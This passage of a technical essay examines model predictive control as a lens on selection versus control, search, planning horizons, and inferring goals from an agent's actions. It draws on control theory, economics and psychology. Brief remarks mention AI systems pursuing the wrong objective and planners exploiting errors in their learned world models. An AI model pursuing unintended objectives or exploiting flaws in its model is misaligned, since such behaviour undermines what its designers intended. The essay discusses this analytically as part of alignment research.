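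Demski's preferred definition compares selection to offline algorithms, where only the final output matters, and control to online algorithms, where every output matters. It doesn't matter if a neural network gets worse for a while during training, but few companies would train one live on a website that customers are using. In model predictive control, each planning round looks offline because only its final plan matters, while the series of rounds looks online because the system acts on the result of every round.

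The match isn't exact, because the plant keeps changing while the search runs. If the controller in the standard example spends one whole step computing and applies no input in the meantime, the total cost from x = 1 rises from about 4.2 to 17.9. A bad candidate was supposed to waste only computing time, but here that time also raises the total cost. Demski raises a different objection, that evolution by natural selection is plainly a selection process but looks more like an online algorithm than an offline one.

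Demski finally suggests that selection and control are two kinds of analysis. An analyst looking from the inside looks for options, beliefs and goals, and treats a control problem as something to solve by mathematical optimization. An analyst looking from the outside asks only how well the output does in the real environment, where even a learning algorithm gets a single attempt. Some systems, such as a chess program, need both views, as does the two-step planner that never settles. If this suggestion is right, it is a mistake to look for a boundary inside the machine, because both descriptions apply to the whole machine. Demski is still somewhat confused about the issue at the end of the essay.

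### Is search what you do when the mathematics is unsolved?

Demski also considers a search in which evaluating each option takes more and more resources. In the limit, the process can't filter options and has to output one without evaluating it, which makes it pure control. A commenter replied that this is backwards, and that people search when they haven't worked out the control problem. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, no pattern of switching the heater on and off will work better than leaving it on until the water is warm, so someone with the right theory doesn't need to search.

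The standard example supports the commenter, because no search could improve on u = −1.618x. But Demski answered that search works best when the situation is fully known, as in chess, where the rules are certain but nobody has a formula. The same is true of many plants, since adding input limits or ten more state variables can rule out a convenient formula without reducing what an engineer knows about the plant. The formula also needs a model, as the search does. So Demski's reply explains well why a controller contains a search, but it doesn't show where the search ends.

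### Internal structure and outward behaviour

Other commenters ask separately whether a system searches internally and whether it reliably pushes its surroundings toward some target. The standard example shows that the answers are independent, because the two-step planner searches but doesn't reach the target, while the formula u = −1.618x reaches it from every start without searching.

A controller's behaviour toward a single goal reveals little about how it works internally. The gain 1.618 is also optimal, to three decimals, for the plant x(next) = 1.8x + u with stage cost 6x² + u², so the formula alone doesn't identify the plant or the cost. Behaviour toward many goals reveals more. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can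 extract the model from the agent's policy. This narrows the gap between the two questions, but the result doesn't show that the agent searches, because an agent could have an excellent model without using it to compare options.

### Search in the map and in the territory

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth draws the line differently in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). Suppose you want the rock in a pile that comes closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. With a balance scale, you can compare the rocks one by one, discard any heavier than the reference, and keep the heaviest of the rest. You can also weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on the list. The first search runs on the territory, and the second runs on a map.

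You can make the spreadsheet before you know the reference weight and reuse it for other tasks. The balance scale needs fewer assumptions. It relies only on direct comparisons, so a badly calibrated scale or a mislabelled rock can't spoil the result. Wentworth thinks this difference is usually what people have in mind when they distinguish selection from control. Only a model contains the options that a process could have chosen but didn't, so a set of options to select from requires a map.

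On this view, the planner searches in a map, the feedback loop works on the territory, and applying an input is the step from one to the other. Some commenters doubted that the distinction between map and territory is sharp. One described a missile that flies by GPS until it is near its target and then switches to its own sensors. Another argued that someone looking for an ice cream stand with a phone map and their own eyes is searching only in a map that their brain builds from both.

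MPC gives this last objection some support. When measurements are noisy, the search starts from the Kalman filter's estimate of the state, which is partly a prediction. The planner receives this estimate and returns a number, so it never interacts with the real plant directly. Wentworth's distinction can still hold, because it requires only that actual outcomes change the estimate and imagined ones do not.

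### Which loop is outermost?

So far, search has run inside a feedback loop. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo considers the opposite order, in which selection is the outer loop. A dancer first selects a piece to learn and then controls each movement while performing it, and a rocket needs a target before it can steer toward one. Ngo then suggests that the criteria for selection come from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit a conception of who they are, so the outermost loop may be control.

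A commenter objected to one of Ngo's examples, a high-school student who chooses among plans for becoming a chief executive. The student can live only one career, so in Demski's sense the choice is already control. An example of selection would be a dancer who learns half a dozen dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks one. The commenter proposed measuring the difference by how much one has to rely on a model to get from the evaluation to the real thing. The dancer relies on one less than the student does, because the coach's taste is closer to a judge's than an imagined career is to a real one. Another commenter pointed out that trouble with a detail can also make someone reconsider the larger plan, so the layers may all be adjusting to each other at once.

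Ngo calls the idea fairly inchoate, and the claim about identity is a guess about human psychology. The question about criteria applies more clearly to planning controllers, because their search compares sequences by a cost that it doesn't supply. For the off-road vehicle, Baxter and colleagues set the ordinary weights by watching it drive and adjusting them. That outer loop is selection if they can try several sets of weights from the same start and keep the best, as they can in a simulator. On a real hill, every bad set of weights wears out or endangers the vehicle, so the tuning becomes a control problem. The machine's structure doesn't determine which loop is outermost, because one can always include the people who adjust it.

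### One policy, run three ways

The first hard case for the three premises is a policy that engineers can run as a search, a table or a formula. In the section on stored computation, a two-step search, a three-row table and a two-unit network all gave the same input for every state. Only the search satisfies the premise that the controller compares many options, although nobody could tell the three apart by watching the plant.

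One response is that the comparison happened earlier. Demski notes that effective controllers very often come from a search, either inside a model, as when engineers train a network in a physics simulator, or in the real world, as with evolution. This is right for a network trained to imitate a planner. Selection ends on the designer's computer, and control begins perhaps months later, with the first input to the plant.

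It doesn't work for the standard example, whose gain came from solving an equation. For any plant x(next) = ax + u with stage cost qx² + u², the infinite-horizon cost Px² satisfies

P² − (a² + q − 1)P − q = 0

and the gain is aP/(1 + P). Whether solving this equation counts as search depends on the definition. Under the one that Demski was answering, it doesn't, as the section on optimal control explained. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth defines a search process as something that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it, and calls the enumeration of actions mere brute-force search. By that definition the equation is a search process, at least for this family of goals, because it accepts any a and q. The finished rule u = −1.618x is not, because it accepts no goal at all.

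If an engineer raises q from 1 to 6, an online planner uses the new best gain of 1.81 from its next input onward, while the stored rule keeps applying 1.618 until someone replaces it. The case therefore weakens the premise about comparing options, but not the premise that one input reaches the plant and can't be taken back. It also shows that the boundary can't be a feature of the policy, since all three machines have the same policy.

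### Controllers inside searches

Many planners simulate a controller to score their options, so control happens in the model as well as in the plant. In rollout, the planner scores each candidate first input by simulating an existing policy from the next step on. With the policy u = −2x and the state at 1, the first inputs −1, −1.5 and −2 have total costs of 7, 4.5 and 5, which include any further cost of bringing the simulated state to zero under that policy. The planner selects among three first inputs, but feedback steers two of the simulated paths after the first step, and none of the paths is carried out in full.

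The search itself also involves control. Demski observes that a good search algorithm chooses which option to evaluate next and can't recover the processing power it uses on wasted evaluations. The cross-entropy method, for example, can get stuck around a mediocre plan if its early rounds are unlucky. Choosing the plan is still selection, because the order in which the algorithm tries options doesn't affect their scores, but allocating the computing budget is control.

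Tube MPC also makes the boundary between selection and control less clear, because feedback adjusts the planned input after the search has finished. Suppose the planner returns the input −0.7 and expects a state of 0.5, but the measured state is 0.6. The controller then applies −0.7 − 1.618 · 0.1 ≈ −0.86, an input that the search never scored. An averaged plan is also one that the search never scored (see the section on sampling).

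A recent design goes further and optimizes the plan together with the feedback rule for following it. At every control step, the controller in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (2026) updates its feedback gains, uses them to compute how much room to leave below the limits, and then updates the planned trajectory.

These examples show that the input the plant receives may differ from the option the planner selects. The three premises still hold if the options can be policies instead of input sequences and the applied input can come from the selected option plus a correction. A controller that fails in simulation still wastes only time, unlike the same controller failing on the plant.

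### One solver step per measurement

The hardest case is a scheme whose search never finishes. Practitioners rarely solve nonlinear problems to global optimality in real time, because it takes too long. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) therefore examines which guarantees hold for controllers that stop the search early. The most extreme of these uses the *real-time iteration*, which Diehl proposed in 2002, according to *Stability Analysis of Real-Time Methods for Equality Constrained NMPC* (2019).

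It builds on sequential quadratic programming, or SQP, a solver that replaces a nonlinear problem with an approximate one that has a quadratic cost and linear constraints, solves that, and repeats from the answer. The real-time iteration performs a single repetition per measurement:

1. Measure the state.
2. Take one solver step, starting from the previous answer.
3. Apply the first input of the result, even though the solver hasn't converged.
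4. Keep the result as the starting point for the next measurement.

This can work because the measured state is usually close to the predicted one, so the old answer is nearly right. As *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains, a solver of this type converges quadratically when it starts close enough, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to the order of 0.01. The next step also starts from the state the plant actually reached, which corrects part of the last approximation's error.

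The scheme is simple enough to work through on the standard example, again with N = 1 and a terminal cost of 4x². The slope of the total cost with respect to u is 2u + 8(2x + u) = 10u + 16x. To keep the solver as simple as possible, let it take one gradient step of size η:

u(new) = (1 − 10η) · u(old) − 16η · x

This is an ordinary feedback law whose only memory is its previous input. At η = 0.1 the memory term vanishes and the law becomes u = −1.6x, the exact solution to the one-step problem. A Newton-type solver, such as SQP, would choose this step size automatically, because it divides the slope by the curvature, which is 10. On a nonlinear plant, such a solver would only approximate the exact solution, and the other values of η show the effect of the remaining error.

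| Step size η | Solver error after one step, if x stayed fixed | Long-run factor per step in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80% remains | 1.26 |
| 0.05 | 50% remains | 1 |
| 0.08 | 20% remains | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | none | 0.40 |
| 0.12 | overshoots by 20% | 0.70 |
| 0.14 | overshoots by 40% | 1.27 |

If the state stayed fixed, the solver would converge to the best input for any η between 0 and 0.2. With the plant in the loop, the state settles only for η between 0.05 and about 0.13. At η = 0.02 the solver still improves its answer at every step, but the state grows faster than the solver can catch up, and the combined system diverges.

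To find these limits, write the pair (x, u(old)) as one larger state. Its two growth factors are the roots of

z² − (3 − 26η)z + (2 − 20η) = 0

and the loop settles when both have a size below 1. The product of the roots, 2 − 20η, is the plant's growth factor of 2 times the share of the solver error that remains. When the solver doesn't overshoot, the loop settles exactly if this product is below 1.

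Either of two changes would repair the loop at η = 0.02. The controller can run four solver steps per measurement, which leaves 0.8⁴ = 41% of the error, and 2 × 0.41 is below 1. Three steps leave 51%, which is slightly too much. The controller can instead measure more often. With four measurements in the time the state takes to double, the state grows by only 19% between them. If a solver step still leaves 80% of the error, the product is 1.19 × 0.8 = 0.95, so one step per measurement is enough.

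Control theorists have proved that versions of both repairs work for much larger problems. In *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control*, Liao-McPherson, Skibik and colleagues (2020) calculate how many solver steps guarantee stability for linear plants with input limits. They show that a designer can also rescale the optimization problem, adjust the cost weights or shorten the horizon. A shorter horizon helps because it makes the problem easier to solve, although the earlier sections gave reasons to want a long one.

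Zanelli, Tran-Dinh and Diehl (2020), in *A Lyapunov Function for the Combined System-Optimizer Dynamics*, prove stability for nonlinear plants when the time between measurements is short enough. They assume that the controller would be stable if it solved each problem exactly, and that each solver step shrinks the error by a fixed factor. Unlike the proof for suboptimal MPC, theirs doesn't require each new plan to have a lower cost than the last. That requirement is hard to enforce because common solvers pass through plans that violate the constraints.

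Chen, Bullo and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Sampled-data Systems*, prove that one gradient step per measurement is enough for linear plants without hard limits if the controller measures often enough. The rule in the example is the smallest case of their linear system. They also simulated a plant with a position and a velocity, controlled by a planner with a five-step horizon. The system settled at a sampling interval of 0.1 and became unstable at longer intervals. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, also allow the planner's model to leave out fast parts of the plant, such as the current in a motor. With fast enough sampling, the plant settles and the solver's stored plan converges to the optimal one, so the search finishes together with the control task.

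This case undermines two of the premises. A gradient step computes the slope at one point and moves, without comparing candidates. Trials also have consequences, because the controller applies every intermediate answer to the plant, and the error in that answer shifts the state and so changes the next problem. By Demski's criterion about later choices, the solver counts as control.

Liao-McPherson and colleagues describe MPC solved to completion as a fixed rule from state to input, and MPC with a few solver steps per measurement as a controller with its own internal state, the current estimate of the solution. The separation between searching and acting therefore shrinks as the number of steps per measurement falls. With very many steps, the controller searches and then acts, whereas with one step, searching and acting are the same event and there is no separate point at which the search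 produces its result.

It is tempting to save the boundary with Wentworth's distinction, since the numbers 10 and 16 come from the model and the solver is therefore searching in a map. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) does point out that the real-time iteration needs a full dynamic model of the plant. But a controller can take nearly the same step without predicting anything. The slope of the one-step cost is 2u + 8 · (next state). By the time of the next measurement, the plant has produced the next state, so the controller can put the measured value into the formula:

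u(new) = (1 − 2η) · u(old) − 8η · x

This rule never uses the plant's multiplier of 2. It descends the real cost of the last input rather than a predicted cost, so it is a search in the territory, and it settles for η between 0.25 and 0.43. Yet both rules multiply the last input by one constant and the measured state by another, then add the results. Wentworth's distinction still applies, but only to where the constants came from, because the running controller contains just those two numbers and no map.

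In all three cases, the plant follows one path and the controller can't take an input back. Selection is limited to what the controller can discard before it applies an input, so the amount of selection varies between designs and can be zero. Engineers sometimes add a little selection back. The robot controller in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) takes one Newton step per measurement and then checks whether the resulting plan stays within the robot's limits and avoids the obstacles. If it doesn't, the controller falls back on the previous plan. Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter that accepts some options and rejects others, and this controller applies such a filter to a single candidate.

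## Receding-horizon planning as a model of agents

A planning controller searches in a model and steers a plant. Demski once defined an agent as "both a searcher and a controller", meaning something that uses an internal search to accomplish an external control task. MPC fits this definition closely, while thermostats and trees don't, because they run no search. A commenter replied that evolution searches through repeated control, whereas people use repeated search to control things, as MPC does.

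Demski later thought the definition might be too restrictive. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* places strategies on a continuum from brute-force search through Newton's method and calculus to lookup tables. The two-step search and the three-row table from the section on stored computation are far apart on this continuum, yet they control the plant identically. Demski is concerned there with AI systems that pursue the wrong objective, and a system that does so effectively is equally worrying whether or not it searches. The definition therefore helps explain how an agent works, but it can mislead someone who only wants to predict the agent's effects.

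### Beliefs between perception and planning

Alex Flint's account of MPC as a two-level adaptive system, in *Feedback is central to agency*, also explains where an agent's beliefs come from. A self-driving car could store all its sensor data and search jointly for an explanation of the data and a plan. Engineers instead build one process to find an explanation and another to find a plan. Beliefs are what the first process passes to the second, and Flint regards them as a by-product of this division.

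Separating perception from planning saves computation. With 100 explanations and 1,000 plans, scoring every pair takes 100,000 evaluations, while scoring the two lists separately takes 1,100. But the car gets the full saving only if perception passes on a single best explanation. If the planner has to weigh all 100, it must score every plan against each one.

Flint finds it remarkable that agency seems to divide this way in general. Control theory supports a weaker claim. If the model is known, the probabilities of all possible states, given the measurements so far, contain everything a planner needs from the past, and perception can calculate them without information about the goal. A single best estimate is enough only in special cases, such as the one the separation theorem covers. It was not enough for the earlier plant whose input had an unknown sign, where a planner that used the average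 never acted.

Real machines can't store a probability for every possible state, so a designer must choose which information from perception to keep. That choice already depends on the goal. A car approaching two gates needs to know which one is open, but not what colour they are.

The beliefs can also disappear from the finished machine. In the standard example with noisy measurements, the Kalman filter estimates the state and the controller applies −1.618 times the estimate. Combining the two formulas gives

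u(new) = 0.073 · u(old) − 1.309 · (new measurement)

This rule does the same thing as the filter and gain together, but it stores only its last input. An engineer can still recover the belief by dividing that input by −1.618. The design process separated perception from planning, but the controller's behaviour doesn't show whether the machine also computes them separately.

### Households that plan a few quarters ahead

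Economists have used receding-horizon planning to describe people. Standard models of monetary policy assume that households and firms plan for every contingency over an infinite future. Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, replaces this assumption with a procedure taken from chess and go programs. A household plans its spending for the next k periods, carries out only the first period of the plan, and then plans again. It uses a value function learned from experience to score the wealth it would have at the end of the plan. This function has the same role as the terminal cost in MPC.

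Planning and the value function make up for each other's weaknesses. Planning can use every detail of the present situation, but the work grows quickly with the horizon. The value function is quick to apply, but people can learn it only by averaging over broad classes of past situations. If nothing unusual happens and the value function is correct, the household behaves as if it planned over an infinite horizon, just as a one-step controller is optimal when its terminal cost is exact.

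When a central bank makes a new promise, such as to hold interest rates down for years, the standard model predicts implausibly large effects on the economy today. Woodford's households take the promise into account only up to their planning horizon, because the value function they use beyond it reflects past experience, which doesn't include the new policy.

Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2020), in *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, estimated this model from quarterly US data on output growth, inflation and interest rates between 1966 and 2007. They found that about 50% of households and firms plan only for the current quarter and 25% plan for two quarters. With these shares, the effect of an expected change in the real interest rate on output halves with each quarter of delay. A change expected in two years has 1/256 of the effect of the same change today,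 while in the standard model the two effects are equal.

The estimate comes from three national data series, not from observing how anyone plans. A version of the model in which everyone has a one-period horizon fits slightly better than the mixture, so the data support short horizons but provide little evidence about how they vary. *Inflation Expectations with Finite Horizon Planning* (2024), by the same economists, finds that a four-quarter horizon can account for a known pattern in inflation forecasts, which at first react too little to news and later too much.

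### How many moves ahead people plan

Psychologists can observe people's decisions but not the planning behind them. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many to search completely, but its rules are simple enough that a computer can model the players.

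The model scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a line, and searches the most promising continuations first. It adds noise to its scores and randomly overlooks some features, so it makes human-like errors. The researchers fitted it to each player's moves and defined *planning depth* as the length of the best line of play the fitted model finds.

In games between 40 people, the model predicted about 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares its search visited had an average correlation of 0.54 with the squares the players looked at.

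Thirty other people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

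In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, as expected if the measure reflects thinking, but they didn't play better. Under the model, this is because they also overlooked more features at the longest time limit.

The estimated depth of four to six moves is less certain than the differences in depth. It is higher than players' own reports and earlier studies suggest. The fitted model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. Researchers can't tell from moves alone when a player stops searching, but van Opheusden and colleagues found that depth increased with expertise under a range of stopping rules.

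Depth also varies with the task. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a simple model of beginners with an expert model that searches about five moves deep, based on the four-in-a-row results. It concludes that people thinking about an unfamiliar game search much less deeply than the expert model. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* uses puzzles designed to make depth easier to infer. Players trace a path that collects every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always moving to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead.

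*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes one proposed scheme, *plan-until-habit*, in which a person searches to some depth and then relies on values learned by habit, as Woodford's households do. The review also warns that a sophisticated habit learner can appear to plan, and that a planner with wrong assumptions about the task can be mistaken for a habit learner.

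### A planning architecture for AI

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an AI system built around the same loop. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores those results. The actor improves the sequence until its predicted cost is low, carries out the first action or the first few, and repeats. LeCun equates this procedure with receding-horizon MPC, except that the system learns its model and part of its cost.

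The learned part, called the critic, estimates future costs and so acts as a terminal cost. The proposal also includes a faster mode in which a policy acts without planning, and the planner can train this policy. Further modules would set up the system for each task, and it would plan at several levels of detail.

Researchers have built parts of this design. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It plans a robot arm's movements with the cross-entropy method and replans as the arm moves. Like DINO-WM, which LeCun co-wrote, it usually scores a plan by how far the predicted outcome is from a goal image, without a critic. The learned estimate of remaining steps that improved Singh's planner serves part of the critic's function. These systems can also exploit errors in their own models, a problem described in the section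 on longer searches.

### What actions reveal about goals and foresight

All of these uses raise the question of how much an observer can learn about a planner from its actions. Suppose someone watches a controller on the standard example and finds that it always applies −1.5x. At least three agents would do this:

| Agent | Gain on x(next) = 2x + u | Gain on x(next) = 3x + u |
|---|---|---|
| Plans three steps, weighs error and effort equally (x² + u²) | 1.5 | 2.54 |
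| Plans one step, with terminal cost 3x² | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Plans forever, minimizes effort alone (u²), but must bring the state to zero | 1.5 | 2.67 |

The three planners act alike because each chooses its next input using only the cost of effort and the cost it assigns to the next state, and all three assign a cost of 3x² to a next state x. For the one-step planner, this is the terminal cost. For the three-step planner, it is the lowest cost of the two remaining steps, and for the endless planner, it is the least total effort that brings the state to zero.

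Goals and foresight can therefore substitute for each other. If the stage cost is qx² + u², a two-step planner has a gain of 1.5 when q = 3, a three-step planner when q = 1, and a four-step planner when q is about 0.46. The further ahead the agent looks, the less weight it needs to put on error to produce the same actions. A wrong belief can also produce this gain, as when an infinite-horizon planner with equal weights takes the multiplier to be 1.89.

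An agent's actions can still rule out some kinds of agent. In the standard example, every infinite-horizon planner that has a cost of the form qx² + ru², with q ≥ 0 and r > 0, and brings the state to zero has a gain of at least 1.5. The two-step planner's gain of 1 therefore fits none of them. The formula would give a gain of 1 only if q were −r, which would reward distance from the target. An observer who knows the plant can conclude that an agent with a gain of 1 is short-sighted, but cannot tell how far ahead it looks, because a one-step planner with terminal cost x² also has a gain of 1. This is a small instance of a question Kalman asked in 1964, which linear controllers are optimal for some cost.

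Changing the plant can help tell the agents apart. If the multiplier becomes 3 and all three agents know it, their gains differ (last column of the table). But a two-step planner with q = 3 behaves the same as the one-step planner with terminal cost 3x² on any such plant, because the two-step planner's last input is always zero, which makes its second stage cost a terminal cost of 3x². *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) describes a related ambiguity for plants with fewer inputs than state variables, where one can shift cost between the course of a plan and its end without changing the optimal policy.

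Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, give general limits on what an observer can infer about the cost when the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. They assume that the observer knows the plant and the horizon and sees only the controller's inputs. For a plant with one state variable and one input, a gain can determine at most one unknown number in the cost. Watching longer doesn't help, because an observer who knows the gain can predict each further action. Observers learn more from an agent that carries out a whole finite plan, because the gains can change between steps, as in a three-step plan with gains of 1.5, 1 and 0. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) recovers costs from complete trajectories of this type.

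An inferred cost function can be useful even if it isn't the true one. Jin and colleagues simulated a controller that planned ten steps ahead for a plant with two state variables, and recorded eight of its actions. They then predicted its actions with a shorter horizon in 1,000 states it had not visited.

| Method | Average error, horizon 4 | Average error, horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a cost, then plan again | 0.16 | 0.38 |
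| Infer a cost as if the eight actions were one completed plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Copy the observed gain | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The plant's two gains were not enough to determine the three unknown numbers in the cost, and the inferred cost was wrong. It still predicted the controller's behaviour much better than copying did. With 5% noise in the recorded actions, the first two methods did about equally well.

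To infer an agent's goals from its actions, you have to know or assume its horizon and beliefs, and to infer how far ahead it plans, you have to assume something about its goals. Van Opheusden's group had the advantage of many different positions per player and checked that their fitting method could separate planning depth from feature weights. They couldn't rule out that players use features missing from the model, which might make a player with better judgement look like one who plans further ahead.

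### Goals and the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its behaviour. If a mouse walks toward some cheese, its goal could be that piece or any cheese, to eat now or to have for later. An observer has to choose the candidate goals before measuring anything, so the result reflects how well a formal model fits the mouse's behaviour.

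The standard example supports much of this argument. An observer who considers only infinite-horizon planners will conclude that the controller with a gain of 1.5 penalizes only effort, while one who considers only three-step planners will conclude that it penalizes error and effort equally. But the observer's choice doesn't settle everything, since no infinite-horizon planner with a cost of that form fits a gain of 1. And if the controller is an MPC program, an engineer can tell which of the three agents in the table it is by reading its horizon and cost in the code.

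Reading the code helps less with the two-step planner whose second stage cost is really a terminal cost. That cost could be coded as either type, and the planner would behave the same on these plants. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar difficulty for researchers who look for goals inside trained networks, who must also decide how finely to distinguish one goal from another.

### What the model leaves out

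In MPC, a plan is a temporary calculation. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people's plans are also commitments. Someone who has decided to meet a friend at noon doesn't reconsider every few minutes, so the friend can rely on the decision. An MPC controller reconsiders its whole plan at each step, so nobody can rely on the later part. The warm start in suboptimal MPC comes closest to a commitment, but it protects stability and doesn't take others' expectations into account.

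Like the naive agents in the section on re-optimized plans, ordinary MPC also doesn't predict its own re-planning. Woodford models a household with the same limitation. A household that plans eight quarters ahead assumes it will plan only seven quarters ahead next quarter and six the quarter after. To predict its real decision next quarter, it would have to consider the ninth quarter, which is beyond its horizon.

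Other people create the same difficulty, because they plan too. If a chess program looks k moves ahead and assumes that its opponent does the same after its own move, it has to look more than k moves ahead to predict the reply. Woodford's households avoid this by assuming that everyone else's horizon will also shrink with each quarter of the plan. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice racing for the same cheese. If one sees the other turn away, it has to decide whether the other has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the answer depends on what the other mouse expects it to do. The work of calculating an equilibrium for such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MPC designs usually avoid the problem by predicting other agents' behavior as if they didn't react.

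An engineer normally fixes an MPC controller's horizon in advance, whereas people seem to adjust how much they think. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people traced the most rewarding path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen. To save effort, they planned less far ahead or replanned less often, but kept their calculations precise.

*Inflation Uncertainty and Endogenous Planning Horizons* (Gust, Herbst and López-Salido, 2026) extends Woodford's model by assuming that thinking takes effort. A firm setting a price extends its planning horizon one quarter at a time, as long as the improvement in the price is worth the extra effort. Firms in the model plan about four quarters ahead on average, and further when a shock to the economy is large and persistent.

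The standard example shows why large disturbances justify more planning. If all later inputs are optimal, using the four-step planner's gain of 1.6 for one decision, instead of the three-step planner's 1.5, lowers the objective by 0.071x², where x is the state. If the extra step of search adds 0.01 to the objective, it is worth taking when the state is more than about 0.37 from zero. But this calculation uses the exact value function, and a controller that had that function would need to look only one step ahead.
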